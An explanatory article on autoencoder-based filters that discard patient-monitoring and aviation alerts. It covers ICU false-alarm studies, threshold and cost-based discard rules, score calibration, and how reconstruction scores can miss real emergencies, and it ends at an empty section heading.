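# Using anomaly scores to discard alerts in patient monitoring and aviation, and the risk of losing real events

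## Why would anyone discard an alert automatically?

Hospitals and airlines use machines that continuously monitor a patient or an aircraft and notify a person when something seems wrong. A bedside monitor in an intensive care unit (ICU) tracks heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen; aircraft systems track engines, speed, height and nearby traffic. Each sound or message they produce is an alert, though hospital staff and device makers usually say "alarm". Many alerts require no action, so engineers have built alert filters, programs that check each alert the detector raises and either pass it on to a person or discard it. Some filters apply fixed rules. Others learn from data, and some of these score each alert with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress a signal and rebuild it. Any of these filters may discard an alert that required action.

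### From sensor to person

Chambrin, Ravaux and colleagues (1999), in *Multicentric study of monitoring alarms in the adult intensive care unit (ICU)*, describe how an ordinary bedside monitor works. A sensor picks up a signal, such as the heart's electrical activity (the electrocardiogram, or ECG). The monitor amplifies the signal, removes some noise and digitises it. Algorithms then find features of the waveform, such as the spike of each heartbeat, and use them to compute a number, such as beats per minute. The monitor raises an alarm when the number crosses a high or low limit, sometimes only after it has stayed beyond the limit for a few seconds. Other algorithms check for dangerous rhythms. A single patient on a ventilator can have about 40 such alarms switched on, not counting those on infusion pumps and the dialysis machine.

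In most units nothing stands between these alarms and the nurse, who has to judge each one. A filter adds a step, and it can do four things there:

- discard the alert, so that nobody sees it at the time;
- delay it, and drop it if the condition clears up first;
- reroute it to another person or to a queue for later review;
- lower its priority, for example from a sound to a line of text.

Hospitals already do some of this by hand, through the monitor's settings. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes monitors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) on which a "crisis" alarm beeps until someone silences it, while a "message" is silent text. After the study, the hospital changed the alarm for one heart rhythm, which guidelines say needs no treatment, to a message, and expected this to eliminate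 more than 4,000 audible alarms a month. Hospitals have also rerouted alarms. The AAMI's *Alarms Research* describes a community hospital that monitored 79 ward beds without announcing any alarms on the ward, and relied on notifications instead.

If the condition clears during a delay, staff are never alerted to it, although delay seems the mildest of the four. Drew and colleagues cite a calculation that lengthening the delay on blood-oxygen alarms from 5 to 15 seconds could cut them by 70%. The calculation used stored data, with no information on how the longer delay would have affected patients.

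### Real, false and nuisance alerts

A false alert reports an event that did not occur. Drew and colleagues describe a case in which six of seven ECG leads seem to show ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes lethal rhythm, while the seventh shows a normal heartbeat. They inferred from the pattern of leads that the patient was right-handed and doing something like brushing their teeth. The movement had produced an artefact, a disturbance in the signal caused by motion, a loose sensor or electrical noise.

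A nuisance alert is technically correct but needs no action. Van de Ruit (2025) gives an example in *Reduction of Clinical Alarms in the Paediatric Intensive Care Unit* of a patient whose blood oxygen dips just under the limit and recovers without help. If the ventilator and the monitor both sound for the same dip, the duplicate is also a nuisance alert.

A real alert reports an event that occurred and mattered. The categories of alert are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Staff whom van de Ruit interviewed in Rotterdam said that alarms needing no action can still serve as early warnings. Technical messages can also matter a great deal, though they are obvious candidates for discarding. On the UCSF monitors, a noisy ECG first produces a silent "artifact" message. If the noise continues, the monitor suspends all rhythm detection, including detection of lethal rhythms.

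### Why detectors are so sensitive

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2022) explain in *A contrastive learning approach for ICU false arrhythmia alarm reduction* that manufacturers deliberately make ICU rhythm alarms highly sensitive to avoid missing a life-threatening event. A missed cardiac arrest can be fatal, while a false alarm takes up about a minute of a nurse's time. Widening any single alarm limit reduces false alarms but increases missed events. Chambrin and colleagues concluded that limits alone could not sort alarms properly.

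The policy has done well at what it is meant to achieve. Chambrin (2001), a review of the field, cites three ICU studies covering 298, 928 and 1,971 hours of monitoring. None of them recorded a major deterioration without an earlier alarm. Together they cover only about 133 days, which is thin evidence about rare events, and in the longest study staff changed treatment or alarm limits 24 times with no alarm to prompt them. Still, a filter applied after such a detector can't recover events the detector missed, and it can discard alarms for real ones.

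Some of the excess alarms come from an outdated medical belief. When hospital monitoring began in the late 1960s, doctors thought that premature ventricular contractions, which are single early heartbeats, led to lethal rhythms, and they treated them with drugs. A trial published in 1989 found more deaths among patients on the drugs than among those on placebo. Doctors came to regard the beats as needing no action, but the alarms remained. Drew and colleagues counted 854,901 of them in one month, a third of all the alarms the monitors produced. UCSF had silenced these alarms but not switched them off, because in patients on certain drugs a run of early beats may be a sign of a dangerous rhythm to come.

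### How many alerts are false

The reported share of false alarms depends on who counts them and what they count. In *Crying wolf* (Lawless, 1994), staff in a paediatric ICU recorded each alarm as they silenced it, over seven days and 928 patient-hours. Of 2,176 alarms, 68% were false, 26.5% came from staff handling the patient or the equipment, and 5.5% were significant, meaning they led to a change of therapy. These counts may be inaccurate because the staff were busy and were recording their own interruptions.

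For *Poor Prognosis for Existing Monitors in the Intensive Care Unit* (Tsien and Fackler, 1997), a trained observer recorded alarms at one bedspace at a time at Children's Hospital in Boston, and the patient's nurse corroborated each one, according to the commentary *Pulse Oximeter Alarms*. The observer logged 2,942 alarms in 298 hours, about ten an hour. *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* (Clifford, Long and colleagues, 2008) reports that 86% were false, 6% were true but clinically irrelevant, and 8% were true and significant. Some later reviews give the false share as 92%, which includes the irrelevant alarms. The observer worked only in the daytime, when staff handle patients most. Lawless had found nearly twice as many alarms per patient on the day shift as at night, so ten an hour is probably too high an average for a full day.

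In five French adult ICUs, Chambrin and colleagues paid experienced nurses to observe alarms outside their normal shifts. The nurses recorded 3,188 alarms from 131 patients over 1,971 hours. Staff took some action after 27% of them, but this is a generous measure of usefulness because refastening a sensor counted as an action. Only 5.9% of the alarms led anyone to call a doctor. *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU* summarises a smaller observational study with a similar result, in which staff acted within five minutes on 23% of 1,214 alarms, mostly to fix equipment.

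Instead of using bedside observers, Drew and colleagues recorded every waveform and alarm from 461 patients in 77 ICU beds for 31 days in March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed. Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 rhythm alarms against the stored signals and judged 88.8% of them false. When two reviewers rated the same alarms, they agreed 95% of the time.

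Zhou and colleagues quote the 88.8% figure as a false-alarm ratio for ICUs, but the data behind it don't support such a general claim. They cover only six kinds of rhythm alarm, and one patient, whose heartbeat showed up weakly in most leads, produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. The false-alarm rate also differed greatly by type. It was 96.7% for ventricular bradycardia, a slow rhythm, but 32.3% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping. About two in three alarms for ventricular fibrillation, the deadliest rhythm on the list, were therefore true, and a filter tuned to the average rate would be badly suited to them.

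True alarms were not always useful, either. The team confirmed 168 ventricular tachycardia alarms, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Drew and colleagues thought a 30-second alarm delay would go too far because all 12 episodes were life-threatening.

Halley Ruppel of Yale and colleagues reviewed 12 studies and also concluded that most ICU alarms are inaccurate or clinically irrelevant, as Medical Xpress reported in *Most ICU patient alarms not clinically accurate or relevant* (2018). Van de Ruit cites studies of paediatric units in which 87% to 97% of alarms were non-actionable. Definitions differ too much for any single percentage to deserve much trust, but none of these studies found that a third or more of alarms led to action or needed it.

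The best technical argument for filtering, also from the UCSF data, is that the monitor already records much of what a program would need to reject false alarms. In 91% of the false alarms for asystole (no heartbeat), a heartbeat was plainly visible in at least one ECG lead that the monitor was recording. Only about 9% of all the false alarms had a signal too poor to read. This evidence is an equally good argument for building better detectors.

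### What overload does

Alarms in ICUs can exceed 80 decibels, and Chambrin and colleagues link them to lost sleep for patients and stress for staff. Busy nurses may try to pick out the urgent alarms by sound alone, but in one test experienced nurses recognised only 38% of the vital ones. People also stop noticing alarms, which hospitals call alarm fatigue, and nurses respond more slowly after hearing many useless ones. In one death in 2010, the patient's monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the cardiac arrest, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed.

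US counts of such deaths vary by source. ECRI, a nonprofit that studies the safety of medical devices, searched the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) incident database for the Boston Globe. It found 216 deaths from 2005 to mid-2010 that involved problems with monitor alarms, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Alarm fatigue hurts patient care, overwhelms nurses*. The Globe's reporter, Kowalczyk (2011), wrote that the device had usually not broken; in many cases staff had reacted without urgency or had not noticed the alarm. ABC News's *Ventilator Alarms Linked to Patient Deaths* (2011) reported a further analysis, which found 119 deaths in incidents with ventilator alarms between 2005 and May 2011. A malfunctioning ventilator caused only two of them.

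The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, cited a larger figure from the FDA database in its safety alert of April 2013, 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010. Its press release gave the period as "a recent four-year period". Hospitals had also reported 98 alarm-related events directly to the Commission between January 2009 and June 2012, and ECRI (2013) notes that 80 of those ended in death. The two counts overlap, so they should not be added together. Both are probably too low, because the Commission's chief medical officer told KFF Health News, in *Got alarm fatigue?*, that its reports may represent only a small portion of the total.

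A filter might not have saved these patients, because "alarm-related" covers limits that staff set wrongly and alarms that nobody could hear, as well as alarm fatigue. In an account that the Massachusetts Nurses Association (2011) republished, the Globe traced at least 11 deaths in Massachusetts since 2005 to a missing or inadequate response to heart-monitor alarms. At least three involved an alarm for a detached lead, and three involved an alarm for a low battery or some other malfunction. A filter meant to spare nurses might remove technical alerts like these first.

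### Two ways to count the losses

Suppose a detector raises 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are real and 900 are false, leaving out nuisance alerts for simplicity. A filter removes 90% of the false alerts and 1% of the real ones.

| | Real | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by the detector | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Shown to staff | 99 | 90 | 189 |
| Discarded | 1 | 810 | 811 |

Staff now see 189 alerts instead of 1,000, and the share that are real has risen from 10% to 52%. One real alert was among those discarded.

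The filter discarded one real alert, which can be reported as 1% of the 100 real alerts or as 0.12% of the 811 discarded alerts. An auditor who reviews the discarded alerts will find that 0.12% were real, but a patient whose heart has just stopped faces a 1% chance that the filter will discard the alert.

The auditor's figure, the share of discarded alerts that were real, can be badly misleading when real alerts are rare. If only 10 of 1,000 alerts are real and a filter discards all 1,000, the figure is only 1%, even though all 10 real alerts were lost.

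Small error rates also add up, because the UCSF units produced about 12,300 audible alarms a day. If a tenth of them were real, a filter that lost 1% of real alerts would discard about a dozen every day, most of them minor. If it lost every kind of real alert at the same rate, it would discard a life-threatening ventricular tachycardia alarm about every eight months. But it may well lose some kinds more often than others. Clifford and colleagues warn that noise removal can throw away outliers that are real events, and that in intensive care the rare outliers are often the readings of most interest.

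## How does a reconstruction score become a decision to discard?

An autoencoder rebuilds each stretch of signal, and the reconstruction error is a single number that measures how far the rebuilt signal is from the original. Engineers mostly use this number to raise alerts, but alert filters use it to screen existing ones. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the same problem in network security, treats screening as a separate task from tuning the detector. The score calculation is the same in both uses, but two filters that compute identical scores can make opposite decisions about every alert.

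### From signal to score

*Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to simulated jet engines. The researchers cut the readings from 21 sensors into overlapping windows of 10 operating cycles, about 5% of an engine's life, so each window holds 210 readings. An encoder compresses each window into four numbers, and a decoder approximately reconstructs the 210 readings from them. Training adjusts both networks to minimize the average reconstruction error. The training data covers only the first 85% of each engine's life, which the researchers assume to be healthy.

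For a window with s sensors and w time steps, the score is the mean squared error:

score = Σ (x − x̂)² ÷ (s × w)

Here x is a reading, x̂ is its rebuilt value, and the sum runs over every reading in the window. Squaring gives large errors extra weight. *Anomaly Detection for Electro-Hydrostatic Actuators using LSTM Autoencoder* (2026) uses the mean absolute error instead, partly because occasional spikes affect it less.

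Four numbers can't store 210 readings exactly, so the network relies on regularities in its training data and reconstructs readings badly when they don't follow those regularities. A high score therefore shows that a record is unusual, but not necessarily that it is wrong. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* gives an example from cancer registries. A network with limited capacity might store the site of a tumour and drop the patient's sex, because the site usually indicates the sex. It would reconstruct the record of a man with prostate cancer correctly, but it would reconstruct a man with breast cancer as a woman, and his record would get a high score although everything in it is true.

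The basic design has several variants. A denoising autoencoder learns to reconstruct a clean signal from a deliberately corrupted copy. In *Detecting Anomalies of Satellite Power Subsystem via Stage-Training Denoising Autoencoders*, this variant produced 98 false alarms on satellite power data, compared with 776 for a plain autoencoder. A recurrent autoencoder, usually built from long short-term memory (LSTM) units, reads the window in order and retains information from earlier readings; the jet-engine system is one. A variational autoencoder encodes each window as a probability distribution, typically a mean and a standard deviation, and rebuilds the signal from a random draw from that distribution. *DeepClean* (Edinburgh, Smielewski and colleagues, 2019) uses this variant for blood-pressure waveforms because a plain autoencoder's codes tend to be poorly organised and its predictions overconfident.

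### Setting the threshold

Sánchez and colleagues set their threshold from the training errors:

threshold = mean + λ × standard deviation

They suggest a value such as 2.5 for λ, and a larger λ flags fewer windows. Other designers pick a percentile. Edinburgh and colleagues use the 90th percentile of the training errors, while *Real-Time Predictive Maintenance using Autoencoder Reconstruction and Anomaly Detection* (2021) sets the cut-off so that about 99.99% of healthy data fall below it. *An Attention-Augmented VAE-BiLSTM Framework for Anomaly Detection in 12-Lead ECG Signals* (2025) estimates the threshold on normal recordings held back from training. This is safer because a network usually rebuilds the data it trained on better than new data.

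All these rules control how many ordinary windows a filter keeps, but not how many real emergencies it discards. With a threshold at the 90th percentile, about 10% of windows like the training data will score above it. The calculation gives no estimate of how many real emergencies will score below it, because it uses no examples of emergencies. The 10% figure may not hold in use either, because the threshold comes from ordinary windows. An alert filter receives only windows that have already set off a detector, and those are probably more unusual than average.

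Reconstruction errors also vary among normal signals. *ARES* (Goodge, Hooi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a factory that is busy on weekdays and idle at weekends. The network reconstructs busy days less accurately, so a threshold high enough to accept a normal Tuesday will miss suspicious activity on a Sunday. A sleeping patient and one doing physiotherapy might differ similarly. *ARES* finds the training samples most similar to the new one and subtracts their median error from the new sample's error. An error of 0.1 is then high if the similar samples typically score 0.02, but ordinary if they typically score 0.06.

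Some designers smooth the score over time instead. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), the researchers averaged the error over four consecutive windows because a drone's ordinary turns made it jump. Sánchez and colleagues propose waiting for five consecutive windows above the threshold. Such rules remove brief disturbances but can also remove real events. In *A Two-Stage Cascade for Near-Real-Time Forest Anomaly Detection*, Seint, Chhatkuli and Atwood (2026) at first required repeated flags before their satellite system reported forest loss. They dropped the requirement because it made the system miss slow, selective logging, which crossed the detection threshold only occasionally.

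### Two opposite designs

When a network has learned normal signals, a low score means that the signal looks normal, so a filter designed to remove false alerts discards those with low scores. Seint and colleagues' forest system works this way. A statistical test flags patches whose radar signal has dropped. An encoder trained on undisturbed forest then compares each flagged patch with an earlier image of the same place, and the system discards the lowest-scoring tenth as "normal-looking". This score compares two encoded images, whereas a true reconstruction score would compare an image with its rebuilt version. The percentile cutoff is also crude, because the system scores only flagged patches and so discards about a tenth of them in every scene, even if all of them are real clearings.

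If the network has learned clean signals and the designer wants to remove artefacts, a high score means that the signal looks like an artefact, and the filter discards it. Edinburgh and colleagues trained one such network, DeepClean, on the arterial blood pressure of a single ICU patient. In a test on 200 ten-second windows, it caught about nine in ten of the windows with artefacts. It also wrongly labelled more than a tenth of the clean windows as artefacts, about the share expected from its 90th-percentile threshold.

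*Generalised Label-free Artefact Cleaning for Real-time Medical Pulsatile Time Series* (Chen, Olakorede and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to 180,000 ten-second samples from 150 patients. On recordings from five patients at another hospital, the system was 95.6% accurate. Removing the supposed artefacts cut the number of pulses that counted as high blood pressure by 22%, from 2,134 to 1,661. Chen and colleagues describe this as a reduction in false events, but they report only the totals before and after, so some of the 473 missing pulses may have been real. Their software blanks out the signal rather than cancelling alerts, but a monitor reading the cleaned signal could not raise an alert about pulses that had been removed.

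A filter that discards samples with low scores loses real events that look ordinary. A slow deterioration may stay close to the training data for a long time, and autoencoders sometimes reconstruct plainly abnormal signals well. Preprocessing can make this worse. Chen and colleagues rescale every sample by its own mean and variance, because patients' usual pressures differ too much for a single threshold. Rescaling also removes the absolute pressure from the network's input, so a dangerously low pressure with a normally shaped pulse could score as low as a healthy one. This does little harm in an artefact detector, which keeps low-scoring samples, but would be a serious flaw in a filter that discarded them.

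A filter that discards data with high scores also loses real events that look unusual. Edinburgh and colleagues warn that mistaking a clinical event for an artefact could delay treatment. Their one patient had a regular heartbeat, so they could not test the system on irregular heartbeats. *Recognising Cardiac Abnormalities in Wearable Device Photoplethysmography (PPG) with Deep Learning* (2018) describes another group's autoencoder, trained on about 400,000 clean, regular pulse recordings, which reports a poorly reconstructed pulse as a possible heart abnormality rather than an artefact. An artefact filter trained on the same recordings would discard those pulses. Fixed rules can fail in a similar way. On Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, the stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed was so low that the computers treated the readings as invalid.

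Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*, measured how autoencoder scores respond to noise and unfamiliar diseases. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous recording scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one; 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.99 for recordings too noisy to use. For diseases left out of training, it ranged from 0.78 for hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle, down to 0.59 for heart attacks.

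The heart attacks scored only slightly higher than the healthy recordings and familiar diseases in the comparison. A filter that discarded only extreme scores would probably keep most of them. A filter that discarded low scores would lose many of them, unless it discarded so few recordings that it was barely useful. Ibrahim and colleagues' system rejects recordings with high scores, but only to stop a program from diagnosing recordings it can't handle. They state that a rejected recording may still matter clinically.

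To compare the two designs, suppose the training errors have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02. With λ at 2.5, the threshold is 0.10 + 2.5 × 0.02 = 0.15. Two alerts arrive, with scores of 0.13 and 0.40.

| | Alert scoring 0.13 | Alert scoring 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that discards low scores | Discarded as normal | Shown |
| Filter that discards high scores | Shown | Discarded as artefact |

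The filter that discards low scores would remove the alert at 0.13 even if the patient were slowly bleeding. The alert at 0.40 could come from ventricular fibrillation or from a patient brushing their teeth, and the filter that discards high scores would remove it in either case. A hospital that ran both filters one after the other would see neither alert.

### What a miss costs

The threshold of 0.15 depends only on the spread of the training errors, not on what happens if the filter is wrong. A loss-based rule accounts for those consequences using three quantities: the probability p that the alert is real, the loss R from having someone review it, and the loss M from missing a real alert.

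Showing the alert costs R, whether or not it is real. Discarding it costs nothing if it is false and M if it is real, which averages out at p × M. Discarding is therefore cheaper only when

p × M < R, or p < R ÷ M.

If missing a real event is 100 times as bad as reviewing an alert, the system should discard an alert only when its chance of being real is below 1%. An alert with a 95% chance of being false should still reach a nurse, because its 5% chance of being real is five times that limit.

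*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Elkan points out that this can mean acting on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Medical researchers use a slightly different version of the rule, which counts a biopsy as a harm only if the patient has no cancer. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would accept a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not at a lower one, which means he treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* expresses the same limit as 1 ÷ (4 + 1). The rule for alerts counts every review as a harm, so applying it to biopsies would give 1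 ÷ 4, or 25%. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the two versions give 0.99% and 1%, so the choice hardly matters for alarms.

M is harder to estimate. The network-security survey calls the damage from a suppressed real alert "unbounded". If M were infinite, the limit would be zero and a filter could never discard anything. Anyone who installs a filter to discard alerts has therefore given M a finite value, whether or not they wrote it down. M should also differ between alerts. If missing ventricular fibrillation is 10,000 times as bad as having to review an alert, the limit for that alarm is 0.01%.

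The rule also assumes that a review always catches a real event. If tired staff catch only half the real alerts they see, showing an alert does half as much good, and the limit doubles from 1% to 2%. The case for filtering is therefore stronger on a ward with severe alarm fatigue, though the ward could also try to improve how staff respond to alerts.

The seriousness of missing a real event also affects the choice of threshold, but whether it should be higher or lower depends on the design. Sánchez and colleagues accept that only 20% to 37% of their system's warnings are correct, because an unnecessary inspection costs far less than a missed engine fault. A lower threshold makes their detector more cautious, since it flags more windows for inspection. In a filter that discards high-scoring alerts, a lower threshold would discard more of them, so a designer who reused the detector's cautious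 settings there would increase the risk of losing real events.

### From a score to a probability

The cost rule needs a probability, and a reconstruction score isn't one. A score of 0.13 does not mean a 13% chance of anything, and the same window could score 13 if the signal were measured on another scale. Scores from different detectors aren't comparable either, which *Should I Raise the Red Flag?* (Zohrevand and Glässer, 2019) notes for several common scoring methods. A hospital therefore could not simply apply the same cut-off to a heart monitor and a ventilator.

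The score does have a loose connection to probability. Goodge and colleagues show that if the errors in all d readings of a window follow a standard bell curve, with the same spread for every window, then

−log P(errors) = (d ÷ 2) × log(2π) + ½ × Σ (x − x̂)².

Under that assumption, a larger squared error means a less likely set of errors. But in their own experiments on images of handwritten digits, the spread was far from constant. Even if it were constant, the formula would give only the chance of seeing such errors in a normal signal. The cost rule requires the chance that this alert is real, which also depends on how often real events produce similar errors and how common real alerts are.

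The usual way to get there is to have experts label a sample of past alerts as real or not, and then to fit a curve from score to probability. *Labels in Extremes* (2024) describes two ways of fitting it. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(a × score + b))

Isotonic regression sorts the labelled examples by score and fits a step function that never decreases. It can follow the data more closely than Platt scaling, but it overfits small samples, so Platt scaling is safer when labels are scarce.

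Both methods assume that the probability that an alert is real moves in one direction as the score rises, which may not hold for patient alerts. The lowest scores may come from normal signals, the middle ones from real events and the highest from loose sensors. A curve that can only rise would then give alerts from loose sensors the highest probability of being real. A filter for such data needs a more flexible curve, or a second measurement that separates artefacts from illness.

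Checking that a low limit is met also takes many labeled alerts. If experts check 300 alerts from a band of scores and find none that are real, the hospital can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of alerts in that band are real. For the 0.01% limit, they would have to check about 30,000 and find none.

The probabilities go out of date when the proportion of alerts that are real changes. Elkan's formula corrects them by multiplying the odds that an alert is real by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old. Suppose a filter gives an alert a 1% chance of being real on a ward where 10% of all alerts are real. If the hospital moves the filter to a ward where 30% are real, the same alert has a 3.75% chance. If the limit for discarding is 1%, the alert is now at nearly four times the limit, although its score hasn't changed. The correction assumes that real alerts look the same on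 both wards, and that false alerts do too, which may well be untrue.

### Scores that use labels

Researchers use the term "autoencoder filter" for several quite different methods. A pure reconstruction score comes from a network trained without labels marking alerts as real or false, but people still influence the score by choosing the training data. Edinburgh and colleagues used simple rules to remove the grossly abnormal 2.28% of their recording before training, and Sánchez and colleagues assumed that 85% of engine life was healthy.

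Other systems combine reconstruction with a further learned step. *Determinação Automática de Limiar de Detecção de Ataques em Redes de Computadores* (2025), on detecting attacks on computer networks, replaces the threshold with a second algorithm that decides from the autoencoder's results. Some of the candidate algorithms, such as support vector machines, normally learn from labelled examples. For heart alarms, researchers have trained a denoising autoencoder with labels from the start. Ahmad, Styp-Rekowski and colleagues took an intermediate approach in *Autoencoder-based Condition Monitoring and Anomaly Detection Method for Rotating Machines* (2021), training their network only on normal vibration but setting the threshold on separate data that could include faults.

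In *Single-modal and Multi-modal False Arrhythmia Alarm Reduction*, Mousavi, Fotoohinasab and Afghah (2019) trained a network to classify ICU heart alarms as true or false without reconstructing the signal. With labels, a network can learn to tell a loose sensor from a lethal rhythm even when an autoencoder reconstructs both equally badly. A good result for a classifier is therefore weak evidence that a reconstruction score alone would do as well on the same alarms. The classifier needs examples of each kind of event, though, and the most dangerous events are often the rarest.

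## When does the score miss a real emergency?

A filter that discards low-scoring alerts works only if the autoencoder reconstructs emergencies badly and so gives them high scores. Training doesn't ensure this, because it rewards the network for reconstructing ordinary signals well but doesn't limit what else it can reconstruct. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, proved that the simplest autoencoders reconstruct some very abnormal inputs perfectly, and they found the same fault in more complex ones.

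### Extreme readings that score zero

The proof starts with principal component analysis (PCA), an older statistical method that compresses data much as an autoencoder does. PCA finds the few directions in which the training data vary most. These directions define a flat surface, such as a line for one direction or a plane for two. PCA rebuilds a record by moving it to the nearest point on that surface, and the error depends on how far the record moves. A record already on the surface therefore has zero error. The surface extends without limit, but the training data cover only a small part of it.

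In symbols, let the columns of a matrix V be the directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, so that VᵀV is the identity matrix. After subtracting the average, PCA encodes a record x as xV and rebuilds it as xVVᵀ. Any point a on the surface equals cVᵀ for some list of numbers c. Then

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a.

The rebuilt record equals the original for every c, so a large enough c can put the point arbitrarily far from the training data while its score stays at zero. A linear autoencoder, whose layers only multiply and add, has the same problem. If its training fully succeeds, its encoder is VC and its decoder is C⁻¹Vᵀ for some invertible matrix C. Their product is again VVᵀ because C cancels.

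Suppose that heart rate and breathing rate always rise and fall together in the training data. Heart rate averages 80 beats a minute with a standard deviation of 10, and breathing rate averages 16 breaths a minute with a standard deviation of 2. PCA with one direction fits the line on which both readings are the same number of standard deviations above or below average. The table gives the mean squared error, with both readings measured in standard deviations.

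| Heart rate | Breathing rate | Standard deviations from average | Rebuilt as | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 18 | +1 and +1 | 90 and 18 | 0 |
| 160 | 32 | +8 and +8 | 160 and 32 | 0 |
| 90 | 14 | +1 and −1 | 80 and 16 | 1 |

The patient with a heart rate of 160 may be critically ill but has the lowest possible score, while the last patient is probably fine and has the highest. A filter that discarded low scores would keep the last patient's alert and discard the one for the patient who may be critically ill. Real vital signs never match a pattern exactly, so most ordinary patients would score a little above zero, and the critically ill patient could score lower than any of them.

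### Tests on non-linear networks

Most autoencoders in use are non-linear, and many of their units output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Bouman and Heskes reason that beyond the edge of the training data no more of these units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one there. In their tests on small artificial datasets with two variables, the networks rebuilt some points well outside the data almost perfectly, in one case better than points in much of the normal region. Networks with units whose output levels off at the extremes had less of this problem far from the data. But when the data formed two separate clusters, a network of such units also rebuilt points in a strip between them.

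They then trained a network on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, compressing each image to two numbers. They decoded a grid of such number pairs into new images and measured the network's error in rebuilding each one. One image looked like none of the three digits, yet its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. Another network, trained on 0s and 1s, rebuilt a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while its lowest error for any training image was 1.61.

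These experiments show that the failure can happen, but not how often it would happen on a ward. Bouman and Heskes used no patient or aircraft data. They searched for images that would cause the failure and generated them with the network's own decoder, which probably makes the images unusually easy for the network to rebuild. The failures depended on the choice of digits and the random starting values, and some disappeared from one pass through the training data to the next. Of two networks with the same design, one could therefore be sound and the other faulty, and a hospital could not tell which from normal recordings alone.

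In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the digit network and tested it on real images, with the other seven digits as the anomalies. The AUC was 0.866, so an anomalous digit scored lower than a normal one about 13% of the time. The digit 1 was a particular problem, which the researchers attribute to its position within the range spanned by 4, 5 and 7, much as the patient with a heart rate of 160 lies on the line.

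An autoencoder can get worse at detecting anomalies as it trains. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) trained an autoencoder on simulated sprays of known particles and tested whether it could pick out a hypothetical new kind of spray. The AUC rose early in training, but had fallen to about 0.5, no better than guessing, by the time the network's error in reconstructing the known kind was lowest. Compressing the data further did not help. A designer who trains until the error on normal data is as low as possible could therefore end up with a worse filter, and would need examples of emergencies to detect the problem.

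Anomaly scores can miss signals that are simpler than the training data, which is a well-known weakness. Yamaç and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on sharp photographs and found that it rebuilt heavily blurred ones more accurately. Its AUC for detecting blur was 0.133, so blurred images usually scored as more normal than sharp ones. A flat ECG trace, the sign of asystole, is simpler than any heartbeat. Neither group tested a flat trace, but designers of heart-alarm filters should, especially if the filter has no pulse signal to check the ECG against.

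### Emergencies in the training data

An autoencoder may also reconstruct an emergency well because its training data contained similar ones. ICU recordings come from very sick patients, and few hospitals could check months of them by hand. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) lists ways that records of an attack on a plant can end up in an archive of normal operation, such as missing labels, misaligned event times and careless merging of files. The same mistakes could leave emergencies in a hospital's archive of normal recordings. Sánchez and colleagues run a similar risk by assuming that an engine is healthy for most of its life.

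Even a few anomalies in the training data can make anomaly scores much less accurate. Goodge and colleagues tested this with *ARES*, their method of comparing a sample's error with the errors of similar training samples. In a test that treated nine digits as normal and one as anomalous, the AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.68 when anomalies made up 0.5% of the training data, and to 0.51 at 5%. *ARES* may be unusually sensitive, since its comparison samples can themselves be anomalies. Using 500 comparison samples instead of 10 kept the AUC at 0.81 with 0.5% contamination.

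Ozbek and colleagues tested 11 detectors, two of them autoencoders, on data from a water-treatment testbed. They contaminated the normal training data by adding attack records equal to 1% to 10% of its size. The autoencoders' performance fell less than that of methods based on local density or distance, but more than that of PCA and some other simple methods. A detector's performance with clean training data did not predict how well it would withstand contamination. The researchers set every threshold using correctly labelled data, which a hospital might not have, so a hospital's results could be worse.

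One remedy is to clean the training data. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposes comparing each record with its reconstruction early in training and removing the suspicious ones. *CLEANet* (2025) gives suspicious records less weight instead. Another remedy is to train the detector on artificial anomalies. In *Robust and Explainable Detector of Time Series Anomaly via Augmenting Multiclass Pseudo-Anomalies* (2025), a detector trained on several kinds of artificial anomalies lost 1.8% of its performance at 5% contamination, while a competing method lost 15.5%.

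Whether cleaning the training data protects patients depends on which scores the filter discards. If it discards low scores, emergencies should be removed from its training data, because a filter that learns to reconstruct them will give them low scores. An artefact filter discards high scores, so it needs to learn the rare but real heart rhythms. If cleaning removes those rhythms, the filter will score them as artefacts and discard their alerts.

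### Changes after training

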